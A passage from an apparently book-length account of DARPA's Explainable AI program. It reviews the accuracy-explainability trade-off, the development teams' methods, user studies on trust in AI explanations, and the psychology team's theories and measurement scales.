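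This is good evidence that a network for images can show more of its reasoning without losing much accuracy. But it still uses deep layers to measure resemblance. A user can see that the network matched the bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but not whether the match was based on color, texture or lighting. The prototype network is easier to explain than the original, but much harder to follow than a rule list.

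Much of the program's data-analysis work was to involve images and video, where Rudin's case is weakest. Her criticism applies more strongly to the chart, because the chart did not distinguish between kinds of data.

### Tests with data and users

Researchers can test the ranking by training several models on the same data and asking people to use them. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues did this for two public policy problems in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). The first was predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was predicting which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors.

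They compared three black-box methods with four interpretable ones. They measured accuracy in the usual way, as the share of correct predictions, but they also assumed that the school could tutor only 25% of students and the assessors could inspect only 25% of houses. The second measure, precision, is therefore the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases that a model ranks highest. These are the results for four of the models:

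| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best black box beat the best interpretable model by only about one percentage point in overall accuracy on both problems, which supports Rudin. For houses, however, the precision of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was seven percentage points higher than that of the best interpretable model. If assessors inspected 1,000 houses flagged by XGBoost, they would find about 70 more that were really above the price threshold than if they inspected 1,000 flagged by the interpretable model. The interpretable models were therefore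 clearly worse on only one of the two problems, and only on one of these two measures.

The decision tree had the lowest accuracy of the trained models on both problems, which is consistent with DARPA's chart. But a school that wanted an interpretable model could use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and lose almost no accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about the far end of DARPA's curve, because none of the black boxes was a deep network. The student data also made the task too easy, because the records of absences and failures included the year the models were supposed to predict. Bell and colleagues thought this was harmless because it helped every model. But if those two columns held most of the predictive information, they could have hidden a difference between the models.

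The more surprising findings came from the user study, in which 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate each used one black-box system and one interpretable system. The interpretable system showed them either a linear formula or a diagram of a decision tree. For the black-box system, some participants saw explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular student or house, and to identify the input that most influenced the model's outputs overall.

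Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either task. Teachers and other education workers were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP. People shown the decision tree did worst at naming the most important input, often because they picked the one at the top of the diagram. Participants also found the interpretable systems more confusing.

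The study does not establish that black boxes need no explanation. Every participant saw an overall ranking of how important the inputs were, so even the version without SHAP came with a simple explanation. Some participants also misunderstood the second task and looked for the input that mattered most in the individual case. The black box they used was a random forest, which had the same precision on houses as the decision tree. XGBoost had the seven-point advantage, but no participant saw that model, so the study does not show that a single model was best in both performance and explainability.

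But the study does undermine the horizontal axis of the chart. DARPA placed decision trees at the explainable end because a person can follow their structure, but someone who can do that may still not be able to predict what a model will do or know which inputs matter. *No silver bullet* makes the related criticism that explanations read directly from interpretable models can contain many unnecessary conditions. For example, a tree might first split borrowers by whether they have a job and then, on both branches, by whether they have missed a payment. The path for one borrower would be "has a job and missed a payment", even though the job made no difference to the result. Software can efficiently remove such conditions for decision trees and rule lists, but a person reading the path may not notice that they are unnecessary.

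Agarwal, at the University of Waterloo, proved within a formal framework that any simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. This does not contradict Rudin, because the improvement may be tiny. In the borrower example, the complex model makes eight fewer mistakes in 1,000 than the single rule. Whether that is worth the loss of transparency depends on the application. Rudin suggested that organizations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, which would at least replace the assumed curve with measurements.

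Complexity can also reduce accuracy. *Psychological AI*, which repeats Rudin's criticism of the chart, cites a review of 97 studies comparing simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity increased the error by 27% on average. The suggested reason is that simple methods do well on poorly defined problems that change over time, where a complex model may fit patterns that soon disappear. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* extends the case for interpretable models to judging how complex a text is when the kind of text changes. This advantage matters more for an intelligence analyst whose data drift away from the training data than for recognizing trucks, which look much the same from one year to the next.

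### When explanation improves accuracy

The program's managers eventually moderated their view. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that the program had "assumed" a tension between performance and explainability, though they maintained that research results at the time were consistent with it. They also reported evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance.

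Gunning and colleagues suspected that a system learns more when it must also produce explanations. A network trained only to name birds can rely on any feature that separates the species in its training photographs, including the background. If training also penalizes it for failing to mention the red spot on a downy woodpecker's crown, it has to learn to detect the spot. They cautioned that this may not work in every case and that researchers still had to find out when it does.

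Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* gave a different kind of example, Guided Zoom. This technique, from the team led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses explanation to check a network's answers. After an image classifier makes its initial predictions, a method originally developed for explanation finds the evidence in the image behind a prediction. Guided Zoom then compares this with the evidence the network relied on for that class in training. For instance, if a network calls an aircraft one variant because of a patch of sky, the evidence should match poorly, and another candidate may replace the first choice. The technique is most useful for classes that look very similar.

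Turek reported results for ResNet-101, a widely used deep network with 101 layers. Guided Zoom raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a data set of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The network made roughly 11% to 15% fewer mistakes as a result.

If the curve means that work on explanation must always reduce accuracy, Guided Zoom refutes it. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that accurate models tend to be harder to explain. The underlying network is as opaque as before, and the complete system has more parts than the original. The explanations help the machine correct itself, but Turek's figures show only that Guided Zoom is slightly more accurate than ResNet-101, not whether people understand its results any better. Placing it on DARPA's chart would also require measuring its explainability, by testing whether users can predict what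 it will do or tell when it is wrong.

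## The teams of 2017 and their probabilistic, mimic and example-based methods

DARPA's eleven development teams and its psychology team began work in May 2017. The table follows DARPA's November 2017 program update, with most technical labels put into plainer words.

| Lead institution | Principal investigator | Model idea | Interface idea | Challenge area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | Deep networks, some built from modules with known jobs | Explanations taken directly from the model, and others chosen to suit the user's beliefs | Both |
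| Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg | Causal model learned by experimenting on a trained network | Narratives the user can explore | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Song-Chun Zhu | Graphs that divide scenes and tasks into parts, joined to deep networks | Explanations by parts, causes and usefulness | Both |
| Oregon State University | Alan Fern | Programs with choice points that deep networks learn to fill | Visual and verbal tools for test pilots | Autonomy |
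| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Mark Stefik | Deep networks under a model of human cognition | Interactive displays for reviewing and training the system | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Geoff Gordon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Interactive explanations of changing systems | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Giedrius Burachas and Mohamed Amer | Deep networks that weight parts of the input | Written reasons shown with visual evidence | Data analysis |
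| Raytheon BBN | William Ferguson | Deep networks with labeled units | Statements, pictures, past cases and rejected alternatives | Data analysis |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | Tractable probabilistic logic models | Decision diagrams the user can explore and correct | Data analysis |
| Texas A&M University | Xia Hu | Shallow models that mimic deep ones | Interactive heat maps and topic clusters | Data analysis |
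| Rutgers University | Patrick Shafto | Model induction | Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching | Data analysis |
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Robert Hoffman | Psychological theory of explanation | None | Psychology |

The portfolio was meant to cover both challenge areas and all three of DARPA's modeling strategies, but it leaned toward deep learning. DARPA listed six of the eleven development teams under deep explanation, including Charles River Analytics, whose main idea was model induction. The test problems were mostly civilian and included strategy games, questions about photographs, cooking videos and news stories. PARC's simulated drone came closest to the test operator in DARPA's original call.

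The teams at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers worked on explanation methods that apply to more than images, and each used a different kind of simplification. Dallas restricted the model, Texas A&M trained a simpler model to mimic the original, and Rutgers left the model unchanged and looked for examples that would teach people what it does.

### Exact answers about a cooking video

The Dallas team wanted to recognize activities in video. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) defined the task as inferring which activities a video contains and assigning each frame to one of them.

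Suppose a probabilistic model describes a kitchen scene with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a knife is in view. These facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion, and the model gives each combination a probability. To find the chance that someone is slicing, given that a knife is in view, a program must in principle add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit. Many kinds of probabilistic model have no shortcut that always works, so programs often compute approximate answers.

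A tractable model has a restricted structure that keeps this addition short. Gunning and Aha mention one type, the cutset network. Its upper part is a decision tree that splits on a few of the facts, with a probability on each branch. Each leaf holds a simple model in which every remaining fact depends directly on at most one other. A program can therefore work through each leaf one fact at a time and combine the results from all the leaves. With 100 leaves and 30 facts, this takes a few thousand small steps instead of a billion, but a restricted model may fit the data less well.

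A user can also ask such a model for the "most probable explanation". This is a technical term for the single most probable combination of everything the system has not observed, given what it has. In an invented example, the system has recognized that somebody is preparing a carrot, and the user wants to know the most probable tool and place. The model's tree splits on the tool:

- A knife has probability 0.7. With a knife, the chance of preparing a carrot is 0.2, and the work happens at the chopping board with probability 0.9 and at the sink with probability 0.1.
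- A peeler has probability 0.3. With a peeler, the chance of preparing a carrot is 0.6, and the work happens at the board with probability 0.4 and at the sink with probability 0.6.

The program picks the better place within each branch and multiplies the probabilities. The knife at the board scores 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126, and the peeler at the sink scores 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108, so the most probable explanation is a knife at the board. The program does not need to score the worse place in either branch, which avoids nearly all the computation in a large model.

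The answer can still mislead, because summed over both places, the knife scores 0.14 and the peeler 0.18, so the person is more likely to be holding a peeler. The most probable combination has only a 39% chance of being right (0.126 out of 0.32). A user would do better to see several explanations, and Gunning and Aha reported that the Dallas interface displayed multiple related ones. It also let users debug the model and suggest alternatives.

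"Exact" here means exact with respect to the model. The team also combined its probabilistic models with neural networks, and an exact calculation cannot correct the error if a network mistakes a cucumber for a carrot.

### First impressions

Researchers used the team's video tool to study how people form a mental model, their own picture of how a system works and what it will do. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked participants to use the tool to check whether people in cooking videos were following a set of kitchen policies. Some policies involved things the system recognized well, and others involved its weaknesses. The researchers varied the order of the policies because they suspected anchoring bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one learns first.

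Participants who saw the system's strengths early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Those who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves and so made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated the system. The participants who made more mistakes still had more accurate mental models of it, so understanding a system's strengths evidently does not ensure that people check it when they should.

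This makes explanations harder to evaluate, because two groups with the same system and the same explanations can end up trusting the system differently. It also matters in practice, since an analyst cannot choose whether a new system performs well in its first week. The experiment was narrower than an analyst's job, however. The public version of the tool works only with predefined questions and videos, according to XAITK's *Explainable Video Activity Search Tool*, a page in the program's software collection.

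*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites several in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever the explanation contained. It also cites a study in which AI experts, like novices, had unwarranted faith in numbers.

### Shallow copies of deep models

Mimic learning, the Texas A&M team's approach, uses two models. Developers train a deep network, the "teacher", on labeled examples in the usual way. They then train a shallower model, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In its simplest form, the student *g* minimizes its disagreement with the teacher *f* over the training inputs:

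$$\sum_{x}\bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2$$

The teacher's outputs are probabilities, which carry more information than the original labels. Two headlines may both be labeled "fake", but if the teacher gives one a 0.95 probability of being fake and the other 0.55, the student can learn that the second is a borderline case.

A mimic has to match the teacher everywhere, while LIME's surrogate model only has to match it near one input. The mimic therefore usually needs to be larger, which makes it harder to read. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to mimics too, since a mimic can reach the teacher's answer through a different computation.

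In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a mimic as one of four models in a fake-news detector. They trained the detector on 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and about 30,600 related articles from Google searches. The mimic's teacher was a network that reads text in both directions, and its student was an XGBoost model with 60 decision trees. Because 60 trees are too many to follow by eye, the student supplied only scores for how much the headline, the articles and their sources each contributed. On test data, the mimic was right 72.1% of the time and the four models together 73.7%.

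The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the data of 201. Participants went through a queue of stories, half of them fake, and picked 12 true ones to share. One group had no assistant, and another saw the detector's predictions without explanations. The other three groups saw the predictions with highlighted keywords, with scores for articles and sources (including the mimic's), or with all of these. The researchers arranged the queue so that the detector was right three times out of four, and they never told participants which stories were true.

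Of the stories shared by participants who saw all the explanations, 75% were true, compared with 68% for participants without an assistant, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But the participants with all the explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the predictions. Participants guessed the detector's next prediction correctly 62% of the time with all the explanations and 55% with only keywords, and neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations.

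Explanations had a clearer effect on trust. Participants who saw keywords agreed with the detector on 51% of stories, while every other group agreed on about 70%. They estimated its accuracy at 46%, compared with 53% in the group without explanations and 59% in the group that saw scores for articles and sources. In their comments, 64% of the keyword group mentioned that the detector relied on keywords, compared with 18% of the group without explanations. Mohseni and colleagues concluded that participants had understood the detector's crude logic and sensibly trusted it less.

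I find this only partly convincing as evidence that explanations prevent overtrust, because on average nobody overestimated the detector.

The detector was 75% accurate in the experiment, and every group guessed lower. The keyword explanations made people's guesses less accurate. Trust would become more appropriate if agreement fell mainly when the detector was wrong, but the reported rates combine its right and wrong predictions. The participants may still have had good reason to distrust it, since a detector that depends on keywords could easily fail once the writers of fake news change their vocabulary.

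### Choosing examples that teach

The Rutgers team treated explanation as a form of teaching. A teacher who wants a student to reach a certain conclusion picks examples that will lead the student there. In Bayesian teaching, the conclusion θ is whatever the AI inferred, such as the label it gave an X-ray, and *D* is a possible set of examples from its training data. The probability of choosing *D* is

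$$P(D\mid\theta)=\frac{P(\theta\mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'}P(\theta\mid D')\,P(D')}$$

*P*(θ | *D*) is the probability that a learner who has seen *D* will reach the AI's conclusion. *P*(*D*) represents any prior preference among examples, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this invented example, an AI has labeled an X-ray "collapsed lung", and the teacher can show one of three other X-rays. The second column gives the probabilities from simulations of the learner. The third column shows the result if the teacher has no prior preference. In the last two columns, the teacher prefers uncluttered images, and the X-ray of the large collapse is full of tubes and wires.

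| Candidate example | P(θ given D) | Result with equal P(D) | P(D) with a preference | Result with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large collapse, similar position | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.316 |
| Small collapse | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| Healthy lung | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.158 |

With equal preferences, the large collapse gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.5 and is the best choice. With the preference for uncluttered images, the products are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.09, so the small collapse becomes the best choice.

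The examples should help the user predict the AI's conclusion, even when that conclusion is wrong. If a network has called a barn a flagpole, good examples should lead the user to expect "flagpole". The method also depends on a realistic simulation of the learner. Rutgers simulated the learner with a network closely related to the one it was explaining, which is convenient but assumes that similar things are difficult for people and for the network.

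### Users who expect the AI to agree with them

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 631 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had mislabelled 100 of the photographs. Depending on their group, workers saw the photographs alone or with four training images, saliency maps or both.

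Workers without explanations mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which the researchers called belief projection. They predicted its answer 85% of the time when it was right but only 33% of the time when it was wrong. Workers shown carefully chosen examples and saliency maps predicted its answer 79% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong, and the overall score rose from 50% to 55%.

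The overall gain depends on how often the classifier fails. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80% to about 75%. They would make no overall difference for a classifier that was right about 64% of the time. The explanations made people better at spotting errors but also more suspicious in general. They could still be useful, because noticing a mistake may be worth far more than confirming a correct answer.

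The saliency maps produced most of this suspicion. They helped workers when the classifier was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Examples had no significant effect overall. Well-chosen examples did beat random ones when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar categories, such as similar dog breeds, whose appearance people had to learn. When the classifier was wrong, the simulated learner's estimate of how helpful the examples would be did not predict whether people guessed correctly, so the theory worked least well where users most need help.

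### The collapsed-lung study

Rutgers then applied the method to medicine, in what Turek described as a collaboration with GE Healthcare. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which he noted is a common battlefield injury. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) recruited seven radiology residents, from hospitals in London and New York, and one medical student.

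For each X-ray, a program drew 10,000 random sets of four training images. Every set contained one correct positive diagnosis by the AI, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. The program fitted a simulated learner to each set and picked from the sets that made the learner almost certain to reach the AI's diagnosis.

Participants first diagnosed eight X-rays themselves. After each diagnosis, they studied the four examples and a saliency map of the X-ray, and predicted the AI's diagnosis, which was wrong for four of the eight. They then saw 16 more X-rays with the AI's diagnoses, again half of them wrong, and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. Eight of these X-rays came with both examples and saliency maps, and the other eight came with only a saliency map of the X-ray itself.

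On average, participants predicted six of the AI's eight decisions correctly, compared with the four expected from guessing. They certified the AI in 46 of 64 cases (72%) when it was right and in 25 of 64 (39%) when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues interpreted this as appropriate trust.

The study gives little support to Bayesian teaching itself, though, because the examples made no reliable difference to certification. It also doesn't show what the maps contributed, since participants always had one. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, which a competent radiologist could do without any explanation. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis, they cited agreement with the AI as a reason, so they had probably made the same mistake.

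The maps were also unusually informative. The AI had been trained on X-rays on which radiologists had marked the affected area. It estimated the probability of pneumothorax at every pixel, then based its diagnosis on how many pixels had a high probability. The saliency map displayed those probabilities, so a participant who saw a large bright patch could almost infer the diagnosis from it. Maps made afterward for ordinary classifiers can be much worse. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024) cites a benchmark in which the highlighted areas coincided with only 7.0% of the area that radiologists had marked, although the classifier was extremely accurate.

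Turek told the National Academies that radiologists could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition. The comparison is uneven, because the radiologists diagnosed from the X-ray alone but had the map and examples when they predicted the algorithm. Folke and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and covered one disease and one type of image.

The participants' written comments are more encouraging than the statistics. Some refused to certify the AI even though it got the case right, because it looked in the wrong place or did badly on similar patients, such as those with earlier lung surgery. DARPA had hoped its test operator would make this kind of judgment about a drone.

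## Psychological theories of explanation in the program, 2017 to 2021

To choose good examples, the Rutgers team first had to simulate the person who would see them. DARPA wanted the program's twelfth team to produce a more general theory of how people come to understand an AI system, one that all the developers could use. Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the team. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists the other members as Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and himself. Clancey had worked on explanation with MYCIN decades earlier.

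DARPA asked the team to summarize the current theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and validate that model against the results of the developers' experiments. The model would take a description of an explanation, a user and a task, and calculate how well the explanation would work. If it were reliable, developers could use it to compare interface designs before recruiting participants. The team completed the summary but never produced the model, so it could not carry out the validation.

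### What the team took from psychology

The summary grew into *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review of well over a hundred pages that drew on philosophy, psychology, linguistics, education and the history of expert systems. The team described it as a compendium, but a few of its ideas shaped their later work.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has studied how explaining helps people learn, form concepts and connect an event to general principles. The review credits her and two colleagues with showing that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation. Suppose a drone turns back in a strong wind. An operator planning tomorrow's mission needs to know the wind speed at which it turns back, while an engineer who wants to change this behavior needs to know which part of the policy produced it. Lombrozo also found that people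 have preferences about explanations, such as favoring simple ones. This could mislead the operator, who may blame the wind alone when the drone turned back because of both the wind and a low battery.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist outside the team who wrote several papers with it, made AI researchers aware of contrastive explanation. In his survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explainable AI* (2017) puts the question in the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, which philosophers call the foil, is what the person expected.

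*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier whose user expected it to answer "magpie". If the classifier justifies its different answer by pointing to the bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet, the explanation doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A useful explanation would mention how magpies differ, such as their white coloring and larger wingspan. This follows the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation must cite a difference between the two cases. Citing a difference is also easier than listing every cause of the classifier's decision.

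Many explanation methods do not meet Lipton's condition, as Rudin showed with nearly identical saliency maps for a husky and a flute. Miller added that fully explaining each answer is not enough, because the user still has to find the difference between them. The harder problem is for the system to identify or guess what the user expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the person's own reasoning. It also distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "with white patches on its wings, I would have called this bird a magpie". When there are only two possible answers, the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

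In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand complex things better than they do. A driver may feel sure of how cruise control works without knowing that a basic system does not brake on a steep descent. Trying to explain the device aloud usually exposes the gap. The XAI team also took this as a warning that users who received more explanation might feel they understood a system better, and trust it more, even if their understanding had not improved.

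Research on self-explanation offered a partial remedy. Michelene Chi and her colleagues studied how students learn from worked examples. The team concluded from this line of research that people learn more when they explain the material to themselves. For instance, a physics student might stop at one line of a solution and work out why the rope's tension equals the weight of the block. The team expected users of AI systems to explain to themselves whatever the system showed them. An analyst who sees a bright patch over a truck will make up a reason for it, which may be wrong.

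### Surprise and storytelling

For an account of how people arrive at such reasons, the team turned to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, assembled his scattered remarks into five steps. In an invented example, an analyst's system flags a video of an empty parking lot as "loading":

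1. The analyst notices something surprising, since there is no truck in the video.
2. The analyst thinks of possible explanations. The system may have mistaken a shadow for a truck, or it may flag almost anything from this particular camera.
3. The analyst judges how plausible each one is, and remembers other false alarms from the same camera.
4. The analyst settles on the camera as the likely cause.
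5. The analyst looks at more videos from that camera, and drops the explanation if they don't fit.

Philosophers and computer scientists have often reduced this process to a single inference, that the hypothesis that best explains the facts is probably true. Hoffman and his coauthors objected that abduction takes time and depends on what the person already knows. The last step of the process matters most for explainable AI because the user has to do something. A system that displays one explanation of one flagged video leaves the analyst at the fourth step, with no way to check the explanation.

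Klein had reached a similar view through naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions at work. He found that experts often recognize a situation and act on it without comparing options, but have to work harder when something surprises them. In the "Plausibility Cycle" that Klein, Hoffman and Mueller described for the program, a surprised person builds a story about what happened, finds gaps in it, tries to fill them and tests the result. Klein's earlier work on how people make sense of events adds a loop that Peirce's steps lack, in which the story a person has in mind also determines what that person looks for. For example, an analyst who suspects a camera will start to notice camera numbers that seemed irrelevant before.

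People who explain things to each other have an advantage over someone working alone, because the explainer can see when the listener is lost. The team's review describes how Klein and others applied the linguistic idea of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share, to teamwork. Members of a good team keep checking that they understand the situation the same way, and they resolve any differences they find. A pilot who leaves the planned route tells the copilot about the storm ahead, but doesn't explain how the radar works. Good explainers leave out what listeners already know, since explaining it can suggest that the listeners have misunderstood it. Few AI systems of the time could tell what their users already knew.

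### From explanation to trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) put these ideas into a model of the explanation process that developers could use. The process starts when the user receives instructions and forms a rough first mental model of the system, before the system explains anything. For example, an analyst might learn that the system detects trucks and people and then determines whether loading is taking place.

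Next the user works with the system and sees its explanations. If the explanations are good and satisfy the user, the user's mental model should improve. The analyst might learn, for example, that the system often mistakes a person leaning on a truck for one loading it. A better mental model should lead to better performance, which here means catching more real loading and wasting less time on false alarms. It should also lead to appropriate trust and reliance, so that the analyst accepts the system's output on daytime videos of boxes but checks any video in which someone is merely standing near a truck.

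The model is useful mainly because researchers can measure each step separately and find out where an explanation failed. If users say they are satisfied but can't predict what the system will do, the explanation hasn't improved their mental models. If their predictions are good but their work is no better, what they learned from the explanation may be irrelevant to the task.

Mental models are the hardest part to measure because nobody can observe them directly. The team listed eleven methods, including asking users to think aloud, draw a diagram, predict the system's next output or find mistakes in an explanation. Researchers can score a user's account by comparing it with an expert's. The team broke one expert explanation of cruise control into six propositions, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed", so a user who mentions three of them has half of the expert's account.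 The team advised researchers to use more than one method, since an earlier study had found that people who drew better diagrams of a system did not necessarily make better predictions about it.

Each link in the chain is a hypothesis, and some evidence goes against it. Hoffman and his coauthors themselves cited research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In the program's own cooking-video experiment, the Dallas team found that better mental models went with more mistakes. The illusion of explanatory depth weakens the link between satisfaction and understanding, because people can be most satisfied when they have stopped noticing what they don't know.

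The team came to agree that the chain was too simple. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revision of the metrics paper, calls it "deficient" as a psychological model. The revision keeps the chain as a guide to what researchers should measure, but adds that people can reach an understanding in many ways. Some users know they are confused but don't know what to ask, and others are not curious at all.

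### Good explanations and satisfied users

The team distinguished the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers can judge goodness before anyone uses the system, though the judges should not be the people who built it. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they understand the system after working with it. An engineer might judge a paragraph about a network's layers to be clear and complete, while an analyst might be dissatisfied with it because it doesn't help them analyze the next video.

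For goodness, the team wrote a checklist of seven yes-or-no items. One asks whether the explanation is "actionable", meaning that it helps the reader know how to use the tool. Others ask whether it is detailed enough and whether it shows how reliable the tool is. For satisfaction, the team wrote eight statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are three of them, slightly shortened:

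- "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [tool]."

The two lists overlap almost completely and differ mainly in who answers them and when. The goodness checklist even includes an item on whether the explanation is satisfying, so an independent judge has to imagine being a user.

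A more serious weakness is that neither list includes an item on whether the explanation is true. A network trained to write plausible sentences about another network's decisions could therefore score well on both lists even if its sentences were false. When Hoffman (2019) presented the measures to the National Academies, his slide of goodness criteria from the literature began with "veridicality or fidelity", meaning that the explanation matches what the system really does, but the checklist has no such item. However, the researchers who fill in the checklist may have no way of knowing what a deep network really does, and users certainly don't.

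The evidence that the satisfaction scale works is thin. The team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of program researchers to mark each of nine items as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. It then computed a ratio from −1 to +1 that is positive when more than half of the raters approve of an item. The team counted "useful" as approval, which made it fairly easy for an item to pass. Even so, the average among raters with doctorates was 0.43, below the team's cited standard of at least 0.50. The average among computer scientists was 0.60. The team considered the agreement reasonably high. It dropped one item, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. Only three raters described themselves as psychologists, and the raters were not the analysts and operators for whom the program was meant.

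The scale's internal consistency was better. The team reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. This result indicates that the items measure something in common, but that could be, for example, a general liking for the system rather than satisfaction with an explanation.

To test whether good explanations would score higher on the scale than bad ones, the team asked eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute to rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts had written the good explanations. The team wrote the bad ones, deliberately including irrelevant details and errors, such as the claim that cruise control tries to hold the engine's speed constant. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with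 so few raters it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (the team reported *p* < .08).

The published numbers also contain mistakes. An average of 42.75 is impossible on the eight-item scale, which has a maximum score of 40, but possible on the nine-item version, which has a maximum of 45. The reported test statistic, 0.455, is also far too small for the reported *p*-value, and 4.55 would fit much better. These may only be reporting errors. But the team was too confident in concluding from this small experiment and the ratings at the DARPA meeting that the scale "is valid". None of the three topics was an AI system explaining its own decision, and a scale that can detect deliberately bad explanations might not detect smaller differences between two serious attempts.

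The 2023 revision shortened the scale to seven items by removing the one about when to trust the tool. It also included the caveat that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is fragmentary or flawed. Trust has a separate eight-item scale, which includes "I am wary of the [tool]" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". No real system is always correct, so users with appropriate trust should disagree with the second statement, and a high score can indicate too much trust. To judge whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to compare it with how often the system is right, as the Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators and several of the teams later tried to do.

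### Why there was no computational model

In their 2021 retrospective, the program's managers wrote that developing computational models of explanation "proved to be a bridge too far". They credited the team with a deep understanding of the subject and with descriptive models, such as the chain from explanation to trust, that were critical to the program's evaluations. They did not say why the computational model failed, but the team's work suggests several reasons.

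The most basic problem is that a computational model needs definite inputs. DARPA had imagined predicting an explanation's effectiveness as if it were a property of the explanation alone. The team concluded instead that whether something explains anything depends on what the user knows, wants and expects. A model would therefore need a detailed description of each user as well as of each explanation, but DARPA had told bidders that they did not have to adapt their systems to what individual users knew.

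Simulating the user's reasoning is also difficult. In the abduction paper, Hoffman and colleagues cited a 1991 proof that finding the best explanation is "NP-hard" in general, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The best explanation here is one that is plausible, covers all the data and contains nothing unnecessary. The difficulty comes partly from hypotheses that exclude each other or cancel each other's effects. The proof is less of an obstacle to simulating people, because they settle for an explanation that seems plausible, and a program could take similar shortcuts. But it would have to take the same shortcuts as people, using the same background knowledge, and nobody knew how to write all of that down.

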